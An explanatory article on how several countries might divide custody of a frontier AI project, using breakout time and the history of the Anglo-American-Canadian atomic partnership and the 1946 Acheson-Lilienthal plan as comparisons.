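# Dividing a National-Scale AI Project Among Several Countries

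## What it means to divide an AI project among countries

Dividing an AI project among countries means that several states build one very capable AI system together, and each keeps something the others need. One might make the chips, another run the data centre and a third store the finished model. If the division works, no member can finish the system or use it without the rest. Most proposals of this kind concern frontier models, which are at or near the highest level of capability at a given time, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do essentially all economically useful work that people do. The idea draws on earlier joint projects to build bombs, reactors and aircraft. People who discuss it often cite the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs with British and Canadian help.

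### What there is to divide

A frontier AI project needs at least nine kinds of component. They differ considerably in what a supplier can still withhold once the project is running, and most of the difficulty of dividing a project among countries comes from this difference.

| Component | What it does | What its supplier can still withhold later |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Do the arithmetic of training and running a model | New deliveries and repairs; installed chips keep working |
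| Chip-making machines | Produce the chips | New machines, spare parts, servicing |
| Data centres | House, connect and cool the chips | Access to the building, at once |
| Power | Runs the chips and the cooling | Electricity, at once, unless the site has its own generators |
| Data | The text, code, images and records from which a model learns | Only new data, once the others have copies |
| Algorithms | The methods and programs that turn data into a model | Only later improvements |
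| Model weights | The numbers learned in training that make up the model | Nothing, once another member has a full copy |
| Cryptographic keys | Short secret numbers that unlock encrypted weights or authorise a machine to run them | The key, so long as nobody else has seen it or the unlocked weights |
| Staff | Design the system, run it and repair it | Their future work, but not what colleagues have already learned from them |

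People in the field use the word compute for the chips and data centres together, and also for the amount of calculation they do.

Countries can split this list in two ways. Under divided labour, each country makes or supplies a part, but the finished system may end up with one of them. Under divided custody, each country keeps a part that the finished system needs to run. The difference may not become clear until the work is finished. By then, a country that only sold the project chips has little control over the system, while a country that holds a key must consent each time the system starts.

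Sharing money, votes or oversight is different from dividing custody. A government can pay a fifth of the bill, cast a fifth of the votes on the board and send inspectors to the data centre, and still be unable to stop the machines if the host ignores the board. Such rights may be worth having, but they depend on the host keeping its word. Divided custody is an attempt to reduce that dependence.

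### Breakout time

The value of a division depends on breakout time, the time a country would need to finish or run the system alone after quitting or cheating. The term comes from nuclear arms control, where it means the time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb.

Suppose three countries share an AI project. A supplies the chips, B hosts the data centre and its power supply, and C stores the weights. In theory, each can stop the other two. A year after the model goes into service, they quarrel.

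A can stop shipping chips, but those it has already delivered will keep working in B's data centres until they wear out or become outdated, which could take years. A would be in a stronger position if it had built in a kill switch, a mechanism for disabling the chips remotely. A can also fill its own data centre with new chips, but it would have no model to run on them until it obtained the weights or trained a new model from scratch.

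B can cut the power immediately, which stops the service for everybody, or it can leave the power on and carry on alone. Chips can only run a model whose weights are in their memory, so the weights that C stores have been passing through B's building since the first day. If B's technicians made a copy, B's breakout time is close to zero. If C somehow kept the weights encrypted throughout and then withdrew them, B has chips and electricity but no model, and its breakout time is the time it needs to gather the data and people and complete a new training run.

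C still has its copy of the model but has lost its machines. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one, so C might rent enough to run its copy from a company in a fourth country within weeks, if that country's government allowed it.

B is therefore in the strongest position. C's share gives C almost no protection once B has a copy, even though it seemed the most valuable. The ranking would have been different a year earlier, because nobody has the weights before training ends, and a supplier can stall the whole project by stopping chip deliveries. Any estimate of breakout time therefore needs to include the date it applies to.

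Model weights are harder to divide among countries than uranium. A kilogram of uranium taken from a store is missing from it, so inspectors can detect the loss by weighing what remains, and a state that wants more has to run an enrichment plant. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Copying it leaves the original unchanged, so inspectors can't detect the copying by examining the original. A computer's logs might show the transfer, but in the example B's own technicians keep the logs. A departing partner also can't prove that it has kept no copy. Engineers have proposed splitting or encrypting the weights so that no one country has a usable copy, and much depends on whether this works.

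A partner may be able to reproduce the joint model's abilities without having the file. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, argues that adversaries can copy the abilities of publicly released models without breaching anybody's systems. They use distillation, which means asking a model a great many questions and training another model on the answers. In a joint report from November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The committee was arguing for penalties on such extraction, so it may have overstated how much. But if the finding is even half right, a member of a divided project could shorten its breakout time by using the joint model heavily. The committee also describes Chinese open-weight models, which anyone may download, as near the frontier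 in performance, so a country shut out of a joint project has something to fall back on from the first day.

### The Manhattan Project in current policy

The best-known American call for a state AGI project did not propose dividing the project among countries. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It was the first of 32 recommendations, according to MeriTalk, a government technology publication. The Commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as people in all cognitive domains, which is a higher bar than doing most paid work. It gave little detail on how the program would be designed. Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, told Axios (2025) that the project would have to run through contracts with AI companies and that the Commission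 had more or less left that to the executive branch.

A year later President Trump made the same comparison for a different project. His order of 24 November 2025, printed in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". It directs the Department of Energy to build a computing platform, train scientific models on federal datasets and apply them to at least 20 problems in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and critical materials. The order does not mention AGI, and spending depends on what Congress appropriates.

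The Genesis Mission has since grown into a large programme of applied science. Washenko (2026), in *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI*, reported contributions from several agencies. By October 2026 the first year's cohort included 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). The latest awards, worth $159 million, went to work such as a simulated twin of a fusion device and faster calculations in particle physics. Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, reported that eleven companies have pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, including $1 billion from the chip designer Nvidia. The official aim is to double scientific productivity within a decade. Darío Gil, who runs the programme,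 rebutted reports that his office is diverting other research money to it in an interview with Zhang (2026), *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*.

Japan joined Genesis in June 2026, and each government plans to contribute $500 million over five years. Eleven joint teams will have access to American supercomputers and to Japan's Fugaku machine, according to the Department of Energy's *United States and Japan Announce Historic $1 Billion Partnership* (2026). The two countries share funding and access, but each still owns its computers, and either could leave and still have a working programme.

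Frontier models remain with the companies that train them. On 29 September 2026, several of those companies signed a one-page safety accord with Trump, who soon afterwards named four officials to lead a "Super Intelligence Force" ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, noted that the force had no statutory authority or budget, that the accord had no penalties or timeline, and that nobody had asked a European company to sign it.

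According to an opinion piece in the South China Morning Post, the American state owned the Manhattan Project but is a "mere tenant" in Genesis. That is a little unfair, because Genesis is built around national laboratories, but limited state ownership is a real obstacle to dividing a project among countries. A government can give a partner only what it holds, and the US government doesn't own the weights of the leading American models.

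### Is the comparison any use?

In her September 2026 essay *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Rebecca Gibbons argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. She observes that the comparison to nuclear weapons has prevailed over dozens of others, and she thinks analysts have neglected three aspects of it: command and control, safety, and the Manhattan framing itself. On command and control, she grants the analogy some value. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide more or less alone to release a model that might eventually harm millions, so in both cases it is reasonable to worry about so much resting on one person. But the analogy fails because a warhead does its damage directly, while a released model does it later, through users who misuse it. Nuclear weapons also have no counterpart to releasing a capability to the general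 public.

Her point also applies to dividing a project among countries. Requiring several governments to authorize the system's use is an obvious way to prevent any one of them from having sole authority. This works while access to the system is tightly restricted, but does much less once the partners have sold access widely.

Other critics dispute the idea that AI development has a finish line. An article in Lawfare calls it dangerous to imagine AGI as a "wonder weapon" that brings decisive advantage merely by existing, and expects something closer to a general-purpose technology. If so, a country that leaves the project with this year's model gains less than one that left with a bomb design, because next year's model will be better. An older essay from the Federation of American Scientists points out that secrecy affected every part of the Manhattan Project, whereas Genesis announces its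 awards in press releases.

There is still a decent case for keeping the nuclear comparison. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of 43 scholarly works that use the analogy, argues that historical analogies can inform policy even when the technologies differ substantially. In *Why would anyone build it?*, Tallarita (2026) finds that the bomb-makers are perhaps the only precedent for people who keep building something they believe could destroy civilisation. The best argument for using the comparison to study how to divide a project is that much of the evidence concerns governments and very little concerns physics. The United States and Britain signed wartime agreements to share a strategic technology, and Canada took part without signing. The three relied on one another for materials and people, and had to decide what they owed each other once the technology worked.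 We can learn from how they behaved without supposing that weights are like uranium. However, the slowness and bulk of the nuclear work give no reassurance about AI.

### What division is for, and what could go wrong

The first aim is to prevent any single country from dominating. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) addresses the related question of whether to merge Western projects into one, and tentatively concludes against it, mainly because a merger would concentrate power. It also expresses doubt that checks and balances on paper would restrain a project that had become enormously powerful. Divided custody addresses that doubt, because a host that ignores a board still can't run encrypted weights without the key. This protection lasts only as long as the breakout time.

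Advocates also want to pool resources, because few countries have all nine components and many have one or two. They also hope to reduce racing, since developers in a race have reason to skimp on safety, and partners in one project have less reason to race each other. It is harder to predict how countries outside the project would respond. Forethought notes that pooling Western compute could lengthen the American lead over China and so leave time to pause, but could equally push China to centralise and speed up. It does not reach a conclusion on the net effect. A coalition of allies would face the same uncertainty.

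The drawbacks of dividing a project are delay, leaks and deadlock. Forethought expects a merged project to be more bureaucratic than separate ones and possibly less inventive, and one that needs several governments' approval is unlikely to be faster. It also notes that some security weaknesses increase with the number of security systems, and others with the number of people and buildings. A project spread over several countries could easily have more of both kinds. If three countries each keep a full copy of the weights, and each copy has an independent 5 per cent risk of theft in a given year, the chance that at least one is stolen that year is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 per cent.

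Similar arithmetic gives the chance of deadlock. If three members must all consent, and each independently approves nine requests in ten, then 0.9³ of requests go ahead, or about 73 per cent. With seven members the figure is 48 per cent. Allied governments tend to agree or balk together, so the real numbers would probably be better. Requiring only two of three members to consent raises the three-member figure to 97 per cent, but lets two members shut out the third. Some requests should be blocked. The veto is meant to stop a reckless training run, but it also lets a member block an urgent security repair, which could be a disaster.

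Whether the arrangement is a wartime pact or the most developed current proposal, which takes the satellite consortium Intelsat as its model, judging it requires answers to four questions:

- What did each country hold, and did it go on holding it after the work was finished?
- How long would each have needed to do without the others?
- How did the partners check one another?
- How did the arrangement end, or how would it be likely to end?

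## The wartime bomb project of the United States, Britain and Canada

The United States supplied nearly all the money and manpower for the Manhattan Project, but British research persuaded American officials to take the bomb seriously, and Canada refined uranium for it. From August 1943 the project ran under an agreement that gave Britain a say in whether anyone used the weapon. The three countries shared the work of making the bomb but not custody of it. Within a year of the war's end, the United States had a small arsenal and had passed a law that barred it from telling its partners how to build nuclear weapons.

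### Who held what

Britain's share of the work began in March 1940, when Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists at Birmingham, calculated how much uranium-235 a bomb would need. Uranium-235 is the rare form of the metal that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Earlier guesses ran to tons, but they arrived at about one kilogram, as Lee explains in *Crucial?* (2022). Their figure was too low (by late 1942 American planners were allowing for 15 to 25 kilograms), but it made a bomb look like something a government could build. A British committee code-named MAUD set out the necessary steps in July 1941, and by September Churchill and his chiefs of staff had accepted its advice. This made Britain the first state to decide to acquire an atomic bomb, according to Brown in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*. The British project took the cover name Tube Alloys.

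Britain gave away most of the advantage of its early research by sharing the MAUD findings with the Americans. Roosevelt then proposed a joint project, but the British thought they were ahead and were unenthusiastic. Churchill's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, had warned that whoever owned an enrichment plant could dictate terms to everybody else. However much he trusted a neighbour, he said, he did not want to be "completely at his mercy". He was right about the power a plant would give its owner, but Britain couldn't build one. A year after the MAUD report, it lacked the steel and skilled workers for even a pilot version. Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, called the early research "a dwindling asset", and by the time his government wanted to join forces, the Americans had much less reason to agree.

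The United States had the industry and the money. In December 1942 its planners estimated that the whole programme would cost about $400 million, and they proposed pursuing several production methods at once because nobody knew which would work. The programme eventually cost nearly $2 billion, and its workforce peaked at almost 130,000.

Canada had a uranium mine, a refinery at Port Hope in Ontario and, from late 1942, a British-led laboratory in Montreal. The laboratory worked on reactors that use heavy water, a form of water that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. These reactors can make plutonium, the other material suitable for a bomb. Canadian ministers thought they had a strong bargaining position. C. D. Howe, the minister of munitions, told colleagues in January 1944 that Canada was the world's main source of uranium.

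Canada was a distant third among the suppliers of uranium ore. Villa's *Alliance Politics and Atomic Collaboration, 1941-1943* uses American archives to show that before December 1943 the Belgian Congo had produced 6,500 tons of high-grade ore, Colorado 2,000 tons of poorer ore and Canada 690 tons. If the Americans had kept all their production methods going for the whole war, they would have needed 4,404 tons by February 1945, and they could expect 4,518 tons without any from Canada. That margin of under 3 per cent is thinner than Villa's confident tone suggests, but it was a worst case, and dropping a method early would have freed another thousand tons.

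The heavy water plant at Trail, in British Columbia, gave Canada even less leverage. The United States paid the $2.8 million to build it and supplied the design. When relations broke down, a British representative urged Canada to seize the plant. Howe looked into it but went no further. Villa guesses that this was because Canada could not make the Americans hand over the patents and procedures. Unlike the data centre's host in the three-country AI example, Canada had only a half-built plant, and the Americans were about to make heavy water in larger amounts at home.

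Congolese ore mattered more than any of this, and none of the three countries owned it. The Belgian company Union Minière ran the mine. In June 1944 the partners set up the Combined Development Trust to buy ore jointly, which would stop them bidding against each other and keep the ore from anyone else.

### Oak Ridge, Hanford and Los Alamos

The better-known division of the Manhattan Project was among three American sites. Oak Ridge in Tennessee enriched uranium, Hanford in Washington State made plutonium in reactors, and Los Alamos in New Mexico designed and assembled the bombs. No site could produce a bomb alone, but this division differed from one among countries because all three sites answered to one army officer, General Leslie Groves, and one president. It gave no government leverage over any other. The sites were separated partly for safety. Planners first meant to put the reactors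 in Tennessee, then decided that an accident might endanger the surrounding population.

Groves also used the split to control information. Under his policy of compartmentalisation, people learned little beyond what their own jobs required, so most workers at Oak Ridge did not know what the plant was for. The policy also kept manufacturing methods fairly well hidden from the allies. In *Conant on the Role of the British in the Manhattan Project* (2012), Wellerstein notes that the British were almost entirely shut out of Hanford, though the head of their mission, James Chadwick, visited once. Groves also kept the Canadian laboratories largely cut off from American results.

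The policy was much less effective at hiding how the bomb worked. Bomb designers had to know how plutonium behaves, how pure it would be and how much to expect, so the British scientists at Los Alamos learned a great deal about it without seeing the plant that made it. A project built from separate parts needs some people who understand how the parts fit together, and compartmentalization can't hide much from them.

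Some people inside the project thought that withholding information from scientists slowed the work. A wartime memorandum in the UC San Diego Library argues that the government would probably have had faster and cheaper ways to separate uranium if it had given its scientists the basic facts. The argument is plausible but hard to test, since the project delivered a bomb in under three years.

### The exchange breaks down

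In June 1942 Churchill and Roosevelt agreed to share everything, but they did not put the agreement in writing. The International Churchill Society (2013) observes that the Americans in charge of the project could therefore be ignorant of the policy, or pretend to be.

Six months later those Americans decided how much they needed Britain. James Conant, the president of Harvard and one of the project's scientific leaders, argued that allies had only one reason to share military secrets, which was to win the current war. The British had no plans to build production plants during the war, so telling them how to build one would not help. The Military Policy Committee, which oversaw the project, took up his argument in its *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (1942), now in the National Security Archive. It went through the British and Canadian contributions and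 estimated what losing each would cost:

- Britain's research on diffusion, a way of enriching uranium by pushing it through fine barriers as a gas, would be missed, but the Americans had already decided to build without waiting for British trials.
- The heavy water experts moving to Montreal would be useful but not essential.
- The Trail plant would supply half a ton of heavy water a month from the summer of 1943. American plants were due to make several times that by January 1944, so losing it would cause delay and nothing worse.
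- Canadian ore was harder to judge until someone had surveyed Colorado properly.

Before the partnership had a treaty, Vannevar Bush's committee considered whether to end exchange or share everything. It thought the damage to the schedule from ending exchange would be "on the whole slight", which put America's breakout time from the partnership close to zero. It recommended sharing only what the recipient could use during the war, which meant open exchange on diffusion, only basic science on plutonium and heavy water, and nothing on bomb design. Bush warned Roosevelt in a covering letter, held in the National Security Archive (1942), that the British would object.

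In February 1943, Churchill complained by telegram to Roosevelt's aide Harry Hopkins that the US War Department wanted British results while refusing to share its own (*Prime Minister Churchill to the President's Special Assistant (Hopkins)*, 1943). The U.S. State Department's *List of papers* from that spring shows that the complaint achieved little at first. Hopkins asked what the misunderstanding was. Churchill sent a history of the whole collaboration, then asked again for a response three weeks later. In mid-April, Hopkins was still promising an answer by the following Monday.

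Roosevelt eventually restored the exchange, against the advice of Bush and Conant. Britain had acquired no new component in the meantime. The committee had admitted that it was judging the matter apart from other international relations. Those relations probably decided it, since Roosevelt was planning the invasion of Europe with Churchill, who kept complaining about the loss of the exchange.

### The Quebec Agreement

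The two leaders signed the agreement at Quebec on 19 August 1943. Atomic Archive's text of the *Quebec Agreement* (1943) is about a page long, with a preamble and five clauses. The preamble justifies the merger on the grounds that building large plants on both sides of the Atlantic would waste war resources.

The first is a promise never to use the bomb against each other. It cost neither side anything in 1943.

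Under the second clause, neither country would use the bomb against third parties "without each other's consent". This was the closest the agreement came to joint control. The clause applied equally to both countries on paper, although only the United States was going to have a bomb.

The third clause required mutual consent before either government told a third party anything about the project. This caused difficulty over France, because French physicists worked in the Montreal laboratory and wanted to go home after the liberation. The US Army's official history (Office of the Chief of Military History, 1985) treats their return as one of the strains on the partnership.

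Under the fourth clause, the president would set the terms on which Britain shared any post-war industrial or commercial benefits, because the United States was paying most of the cost. Churchill disclaimed any interest in these benefits beyond what the president considered fair. The clause addressed Bush and Conant's suspicion that Britain wanted to join the project to help its post-war industry.

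The fifth clause of the agreement created the Combined Policy Committee in Washington, with three American members, two British and one Canadian. Canada had not signed, but a letter of 11 August to its prime minister, held in the University of Cambridge archives, shows that Churchill proposed giving it a seat. The committee was to agree the programme of work, keep it under review, allocate scarce materials and settle disputes about the agreement, all "subject to the control of the respective Governments". Its members could exchange any information among themselves, and scientists could exchange information freely with counterparts working on "the same sections of the field". Exchange about large plants would be governed by "ad hoc arrangements".

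Robert Norris, Groves's biographer, commented on Wellerstein's article that this last phrase gave Groves exactly the language he needed to withhold engineering knowledge, and that Groves had the arrangements ready. The rule about the same sections also worked against Britain, because Britain had no plants and so had no counterparts to the people who ran the American ones.

The partners checked one another by sitting on the same committee and having staff in the same laboratory, rather than by inspection. As a result, Britain could see much of the work at Los Alamos but almost none of the work at Hanford.

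### The consent clause in July 1945

On 4 July 1945, twelve days before the first test explosion, Britain consented to the use of the bomb against Japan. The U.S. State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1945) briefly record that Field Marshal Wilson gave his government's agreement and added that the prime minister might want to discuss the matter with the president in Berlin. The committee took note. The published extract records no British conditions about targets, warnings or the number of bombs.

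The Americans kept to the clause, but doing so changed nothing. *Britain and Hiroshima* (2023) describes how some senior British officials grew anxious about the consequences of a sudden attack and tried, mainly in 1944, to open talks with Washington on the bomb's wartime use and later control. Churchill blocked them. He wanted Britain and the United States bound together after the war and, by this account, did not really understand how different the new weapon was.

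If Britain had refused its consent, it could only have protested, because the bombs, aircraft and crews were all American. It is hard to imagine a British veto holding in the summer of 1945, with an invasion of Japan in preparation, but Britain consented early and readily, so this was never tested.

### How the partnership ended

Churchill thought he had secured postwar collaboration in September 1944, when he and Roosevelt initialled a memorandum at Roosevelt's house in Hyde Park, New York. Under it, full collaboration for military and commercial purposes would continue after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement". Roosevelt had not consulted his advisers. Bush found out a few days later, when the president raised the subject in front of Cherwell. Bush called this "an extraordinary thing" in Atomic Archive's *Memorandum to Dr. Conant*.

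After Roosevelt died, the responsible American officials could not find an authenticated text of the paper on which the promise of indefinite collaboration depended. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, had to ask the British for a copy. A trusted officer flew a photograph of it to the Potsdam conference with a covering note, *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*.

Truman made a similar promise in November 1945, when he signed a short memorandum with the British and Canadian prime ministers in favour of "full and effective cooperation". The agreement broke down within about five months. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department memorandum by Arneson, traces the quarrel. Britain had announced that it would build reactors to make plutonium and asked for help. Clement Attlee, the new prime minister, argued that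 his country had given up its own work during the war and was entitled to what the joint project had learned. Truman replied that "full and effective cooperation" covered basic science and had never meant the designs of plants. The United Nations Charter also required members to register new treaties, so the negotiators could not revise a secret agreement without making it public, just as talks on international control of atomic energy were starting.

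Congress then settled the question with the Atomic Energy Act of August 1946, usually called the McMahon Act after its sponsor. The act made it a crime to pass on "restricted data", with death as the maximum penalty. The first draft had allowed some international exchange, but Congress tightened it after news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada broke in February 1946. Few of the legislators can have known that they were overriding the Quebec Agreement, which was still secret. The administration did not explain it to the congressional atomic energy committee until 1947.

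The committee learned at the same time that Britain was receiving half of the Congo's new uranium ore under an interim deal made with the United States in July 1946. Britain had no reactors ready to use the ore, so it piled up there while the American programme ran short. Uranium was the one component that Britain could still withhold, and this brought the Americans back to negotiations.

The result was the *modus vivendi* of 7 January 1948. It cancelled the Quebec Agreement, and with it Britain's right to be consulted before the United States used the bomb, a veto Britain could not have enforced. The United States got most of the available ore, including a share of the British stockpile. In return, Britain was promised technical information in nine areas, but only as far as American law allowed, which depended on how American lawyers interpreted it. Britain received less information than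 it wanted, and with hindsight the ore was worth more than what Britain got for it.

The partners were still poor at checking one another. Later in 1948 Lewis Strauss, a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, learned that Britain was working on atomic weapons and plutonium. Bush advised the secretary of defense, in *British Plutonium Production*, that the British had not broken the January arrangement. Brown adds that the Combined Policy Committee had already heard of the British plans from Donald Maclean, a British diplomat who was also a Soviet agent.

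### Britain's breakout time

A cabinet committee in London took the formal decision to build a bomb on 8 January 1947. A few months earlier Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, had come off the telephone with his American counterpart and told colleagues that no successor of his should have to be talked to like that. Britain tested a plutonium bomb off the coast of Western Australia on 3 October 1952. How long it needed to do without its partner depends on where one starts counting:

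| Starting point | Date | Time to the British test |
|---|---|---|
| End of the war | September 1945 | 7 years 1 month |
| McMahon Act | August 1946 | 6 years 2 months |
| Decision to build a bomb | January 1947 | 5 years 9 months |

Britain took about six years, which is not necessarily the fastest it could have gone. The country was close to bankrupt, at peace, and paying for a large conventional military. The Americans, who had far more money and were at war, took two years and seven months from the first chain reaction to their first test.

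Britain's scientists came home with a good understanding of the bomb. William Penney, who led the British weapons work, had been at Los Alamos, and the device he tested was an implosion bomb broadly like the one dropped on Nagasaki, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until it detonates. Others came back from Montreal with experience of reactors. Groves had kept the British out of Hanford, so they did not bring back the design of a plutonium factory, which Attlee asked Truman for in 1946. Britain spent much of the six years building such a factory and running it long enough to make the plutonium for one bomb. The result seems to have been both an offshoot of the American programme and an independent project, as the Nuclear Museum's *British Nuclear Program* (2017) describes it.

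Compartmentalisation probably lengthened Britain's breakout time, because the plants were the slow part of the project. It would have less effect on a project whose slow part was research, since people remember the research when they go home.

America's breakout time was much shorter. The official history of the Manhattan Project described Britain's technical and engineering contribution as "practically nil", a judgement few of the British at Los Alamos would have accepted. Wellerstein credits them with major contributions to making the bomb work. Lee observes that each country's historians have tended to favour their own side. Even on the more generous view, Britain's most important contribution was its 1941 report, which prompted the Americans to act and which Britain could not have withdrawn once they had read it. Canada never tried to build a bomb, so there are no dates from which to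 estimate its breakout time.

The United States resumed the exchange only after Britain had shown it could build nuclear weapons without American help. By 1957 Britain had bombers and fission weapons and had tested a thermonuclear device. In October of that year the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, which badly frightened the American government. Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, wrote to Eisenhower proposing that the two countries pool their efforts. In 1958 Congress amended the law to let the United States share weapon designs with allies that had already made substantial progress, and the two governments signed a Mutual Defence Agreement. Sputnik may have mattered more than the British weapons in bringing about this change, but without those weapons Britain would not have qualified under the amended law.

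### Fuchs and the other spies

Conant had wanted to keep the British out because a secret is easier to keep among fewer people. The case of Klaus Fuchs seems to prove him right. Fuchs was a German-born physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British delegation and afterwards ran theoretical physics at Harwell, Britain's atomic research centre. Early in 1950 he confessed to passing information on fission and thermonuclear bombs to the Soviet Union. Wellerstein ranks him as the most significant of the wartime atomic spies. Brown thinks the material Fuchs passed on explains much of how the Soviet Union could test an implosion bomb in August 1949. According to Houghton, that was half the time American intelligence had predicted. Britain, the official partner, did not test its own bomb until three years later.

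Like Fuchs, Alan Nunn May and Maclean leaked secrets from the allied side. Nunn May, a British physicist in the Montreal laboratory, went to prison in 1946 for spying. Maclean handled atomic affairs at the British embassy in Washington from 1944 to 1948.

But the Soviet Union also had sources at Los Alamos outside the British team. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist, described implosion to Soviet contacts. David Greenglass, an American army machinist, passed on sketches of parts through his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg. Even if Roosevelt had kept every foreigner out of the project, the Soviet Union would still have learned the basic idea of the plutonium bomb.

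That doesn't show that the partnership was harmless. Fuchs was a senior theorist who understood the whole design, and neither Hall nor Greenglass could have supplied everything he did. Having several independent sources also let the Soviet physicists check one account against another. The Americans had not vetted Fuchs themselves. Groves accepted Britain's word about its own people, so the project's security depended on the weaker of two clearance systems. The most damaging spy at a site with thousands of staff came from a delegation of about two dozen. One case can't establish a general rate, but it suggests that the risk from a partner depends more on how much each of its people gets to see than on how many people it sends.

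Roosevelt and Churchill also failed to spot the danger. The third clause of their Hyde Park memorandum, included in Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*, ordered enquiries into the Danish physicist Niels Bohr in case he leaked information to the Russians. Bohr had been urging them to tell the world about the bomb. Fuchs, who was spying for the Soviet Union, had by then been at Los Alamos for about a month.

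Fuchs probably harmed the alliance more by being British than by the information he passed on. After the Soviet test, Britain had pressed for complete collaboration, including on weapons, and his exposure ended the small chance of an agreement. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, wrote that the talks went into "a deep freezer" and stayed there for the rest of his time in office. Hall's spying, which the public did not learn about until the 1990s, had no such effect.

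## The 1946 plan to spread atomic plants among nations

In March 1946, while Congress was working on the law that would end wartime sharing, five consultants to the State Department proposed instead that an international agency own every plant that could make bomb material. The agency would build the plants in several countries, so that no state would gain much by seizing the ones on its own soil. Governments argued about the plan for the rest of the year and never carried it out, but it remains an unusually explicit attempt to discourage cheating by choosing where to build.

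Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) set out the scheme in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report. David Lilienthal, chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority, led the five consultants who wrote it, and Dean Acheson, then under secretary of state, chaired the committee that appointed them. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, was the only physicist among the consultants. Acheson's committee included Bush, Conant and Groves, who had all worked during the war to limit what Britain learned.

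### Why inspection would not be enough

The consultants first considered a treaty that would ban atomic bombs and rely on inspectors to enforce it, but they unanimously rejected the idea. Much of the work of making fuel for a power station is also needed to make a bomb, so an inspector would have to judge what a plant's owner meant to do with its output. They cited one estimate that a single diffusion plant would need 300 inspectors. These would be foreigners with special privileges who would check people as well as meters and would see industrial secrets.

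They also doubted that able people would take the job, and compared the likely recruits to the men who had joined Prohibition squads. An agency that only policed would fall behind the science, and its inspectors could not search intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. Each state would also suspect its neighbours of cheating, which would give it a reason to cheat first.

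The Acheson–Lilienthal Report argued against relying on inspection alone, but called for some inspection in any system. Later treaties have relied on inspection more heavily than the report considered possible.

The plan instead proposed an Atomic Development Authority, under the United Nations, which would do the dangerous work itself. If only the Authority may lawfully mine uranium, any other uranium mine is a violation, whatever its owner intends. Inspectors then only have to find the mine, which is easier than finding out what the ore is for. The Authority's engineers and researchers would also learn about national programmes through ordinary contact with them.

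### Dangerous and safe work

The consultants called an activity dangerous if it solved any of a bomb-maker's three problems: obtaining raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235, and turning that into a weapon. The Authority would therefore have a monopoly on uranium mining, enrichment, plutonium-producing reactors and research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could do the rest under licence. They could use radioactive tracers in medicine, run small research reactors and eventually generate power with fuel leased from the Authority.

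The consultants counted power reactors as safe only because they expected to "denature" the fuel, mixing it with material that would spoil it for bombs but not for reactors. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of the episode for people who work on AI governance, describes this as technically impossible. That is fair for plutonium but harsh for uranium, since a state that wanted bombs from diluted uranium-235 would have to enrich it again. The consultants thought a state that diverted the fuel of one such reactor might need two or three years to make a few weapons. The course slides for Nuclear Policy 101 (2025) list nuclear power plants as "not so safe" on second thought. The consultants expected the line between safe and dangerous activities to move as knowledge grew, and they wanted the Authority to keep redrawing it.

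### Plants in several countries

The consultants saw no way to defend the Authority's plants against the country that hosted them. A United Nations guard could be little more than a token. The real protection would be that other countries had similar plants and stockpiles on their own soil, so a seizure need not leave them at a disadvantage. The consultants wanted the Authority's charter to fix this "strategic balance" in advance. They acknowledged that because Oak Ridge, Hanford and Los Alamos were all in the United States, other nations could rely only on American good intentions or on secret programmes of their own.

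The host countries would have had similar plants instead of different parts of one project, so the plan divided neither labour nor custody. Any of them could have continued alone. The plan was meant to give them all about the same breakout time, long enough for the others to respond.

*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* estimated that a state would need "a year or more" after seizing the Authority's plants to make enough weapons to affect a war. The estimate assumed that the Authority had designed the plants to be hard to misuse and kept its stocks small and, where possible, denatured. Bernard Baruch, who presented the American plan to the United Nations in June 1946, thought a state could have its first bomb in 12 months, and perhaps much sooner if it had prepared in secret. Neither the report nor Baruch gave a calculation. Baruch's caveat matters more than the difference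 between the two figures, since a government planning a seizure would presumably prepare for it.

A simple example shows why the shares matter. Suppose five countries host ten plants. Converting a plant to weapons work takes a year, after which it yields one bomb a month. One country seizes its plants, and the other four respond by taking over theirs. Eighteen months after the seizure, the totals are:

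| Plants and response | Seizing country | Each other country | Other four together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two plants each; the others respond after one month | 12 bombs | 10 | 40 |
| Two plants each; the others respond after six months | 12 bombs | 0 | 0 |
| Six plants for the seizing country, one for each other; the others respond after one month | 36 bombs | 5 | 20 |

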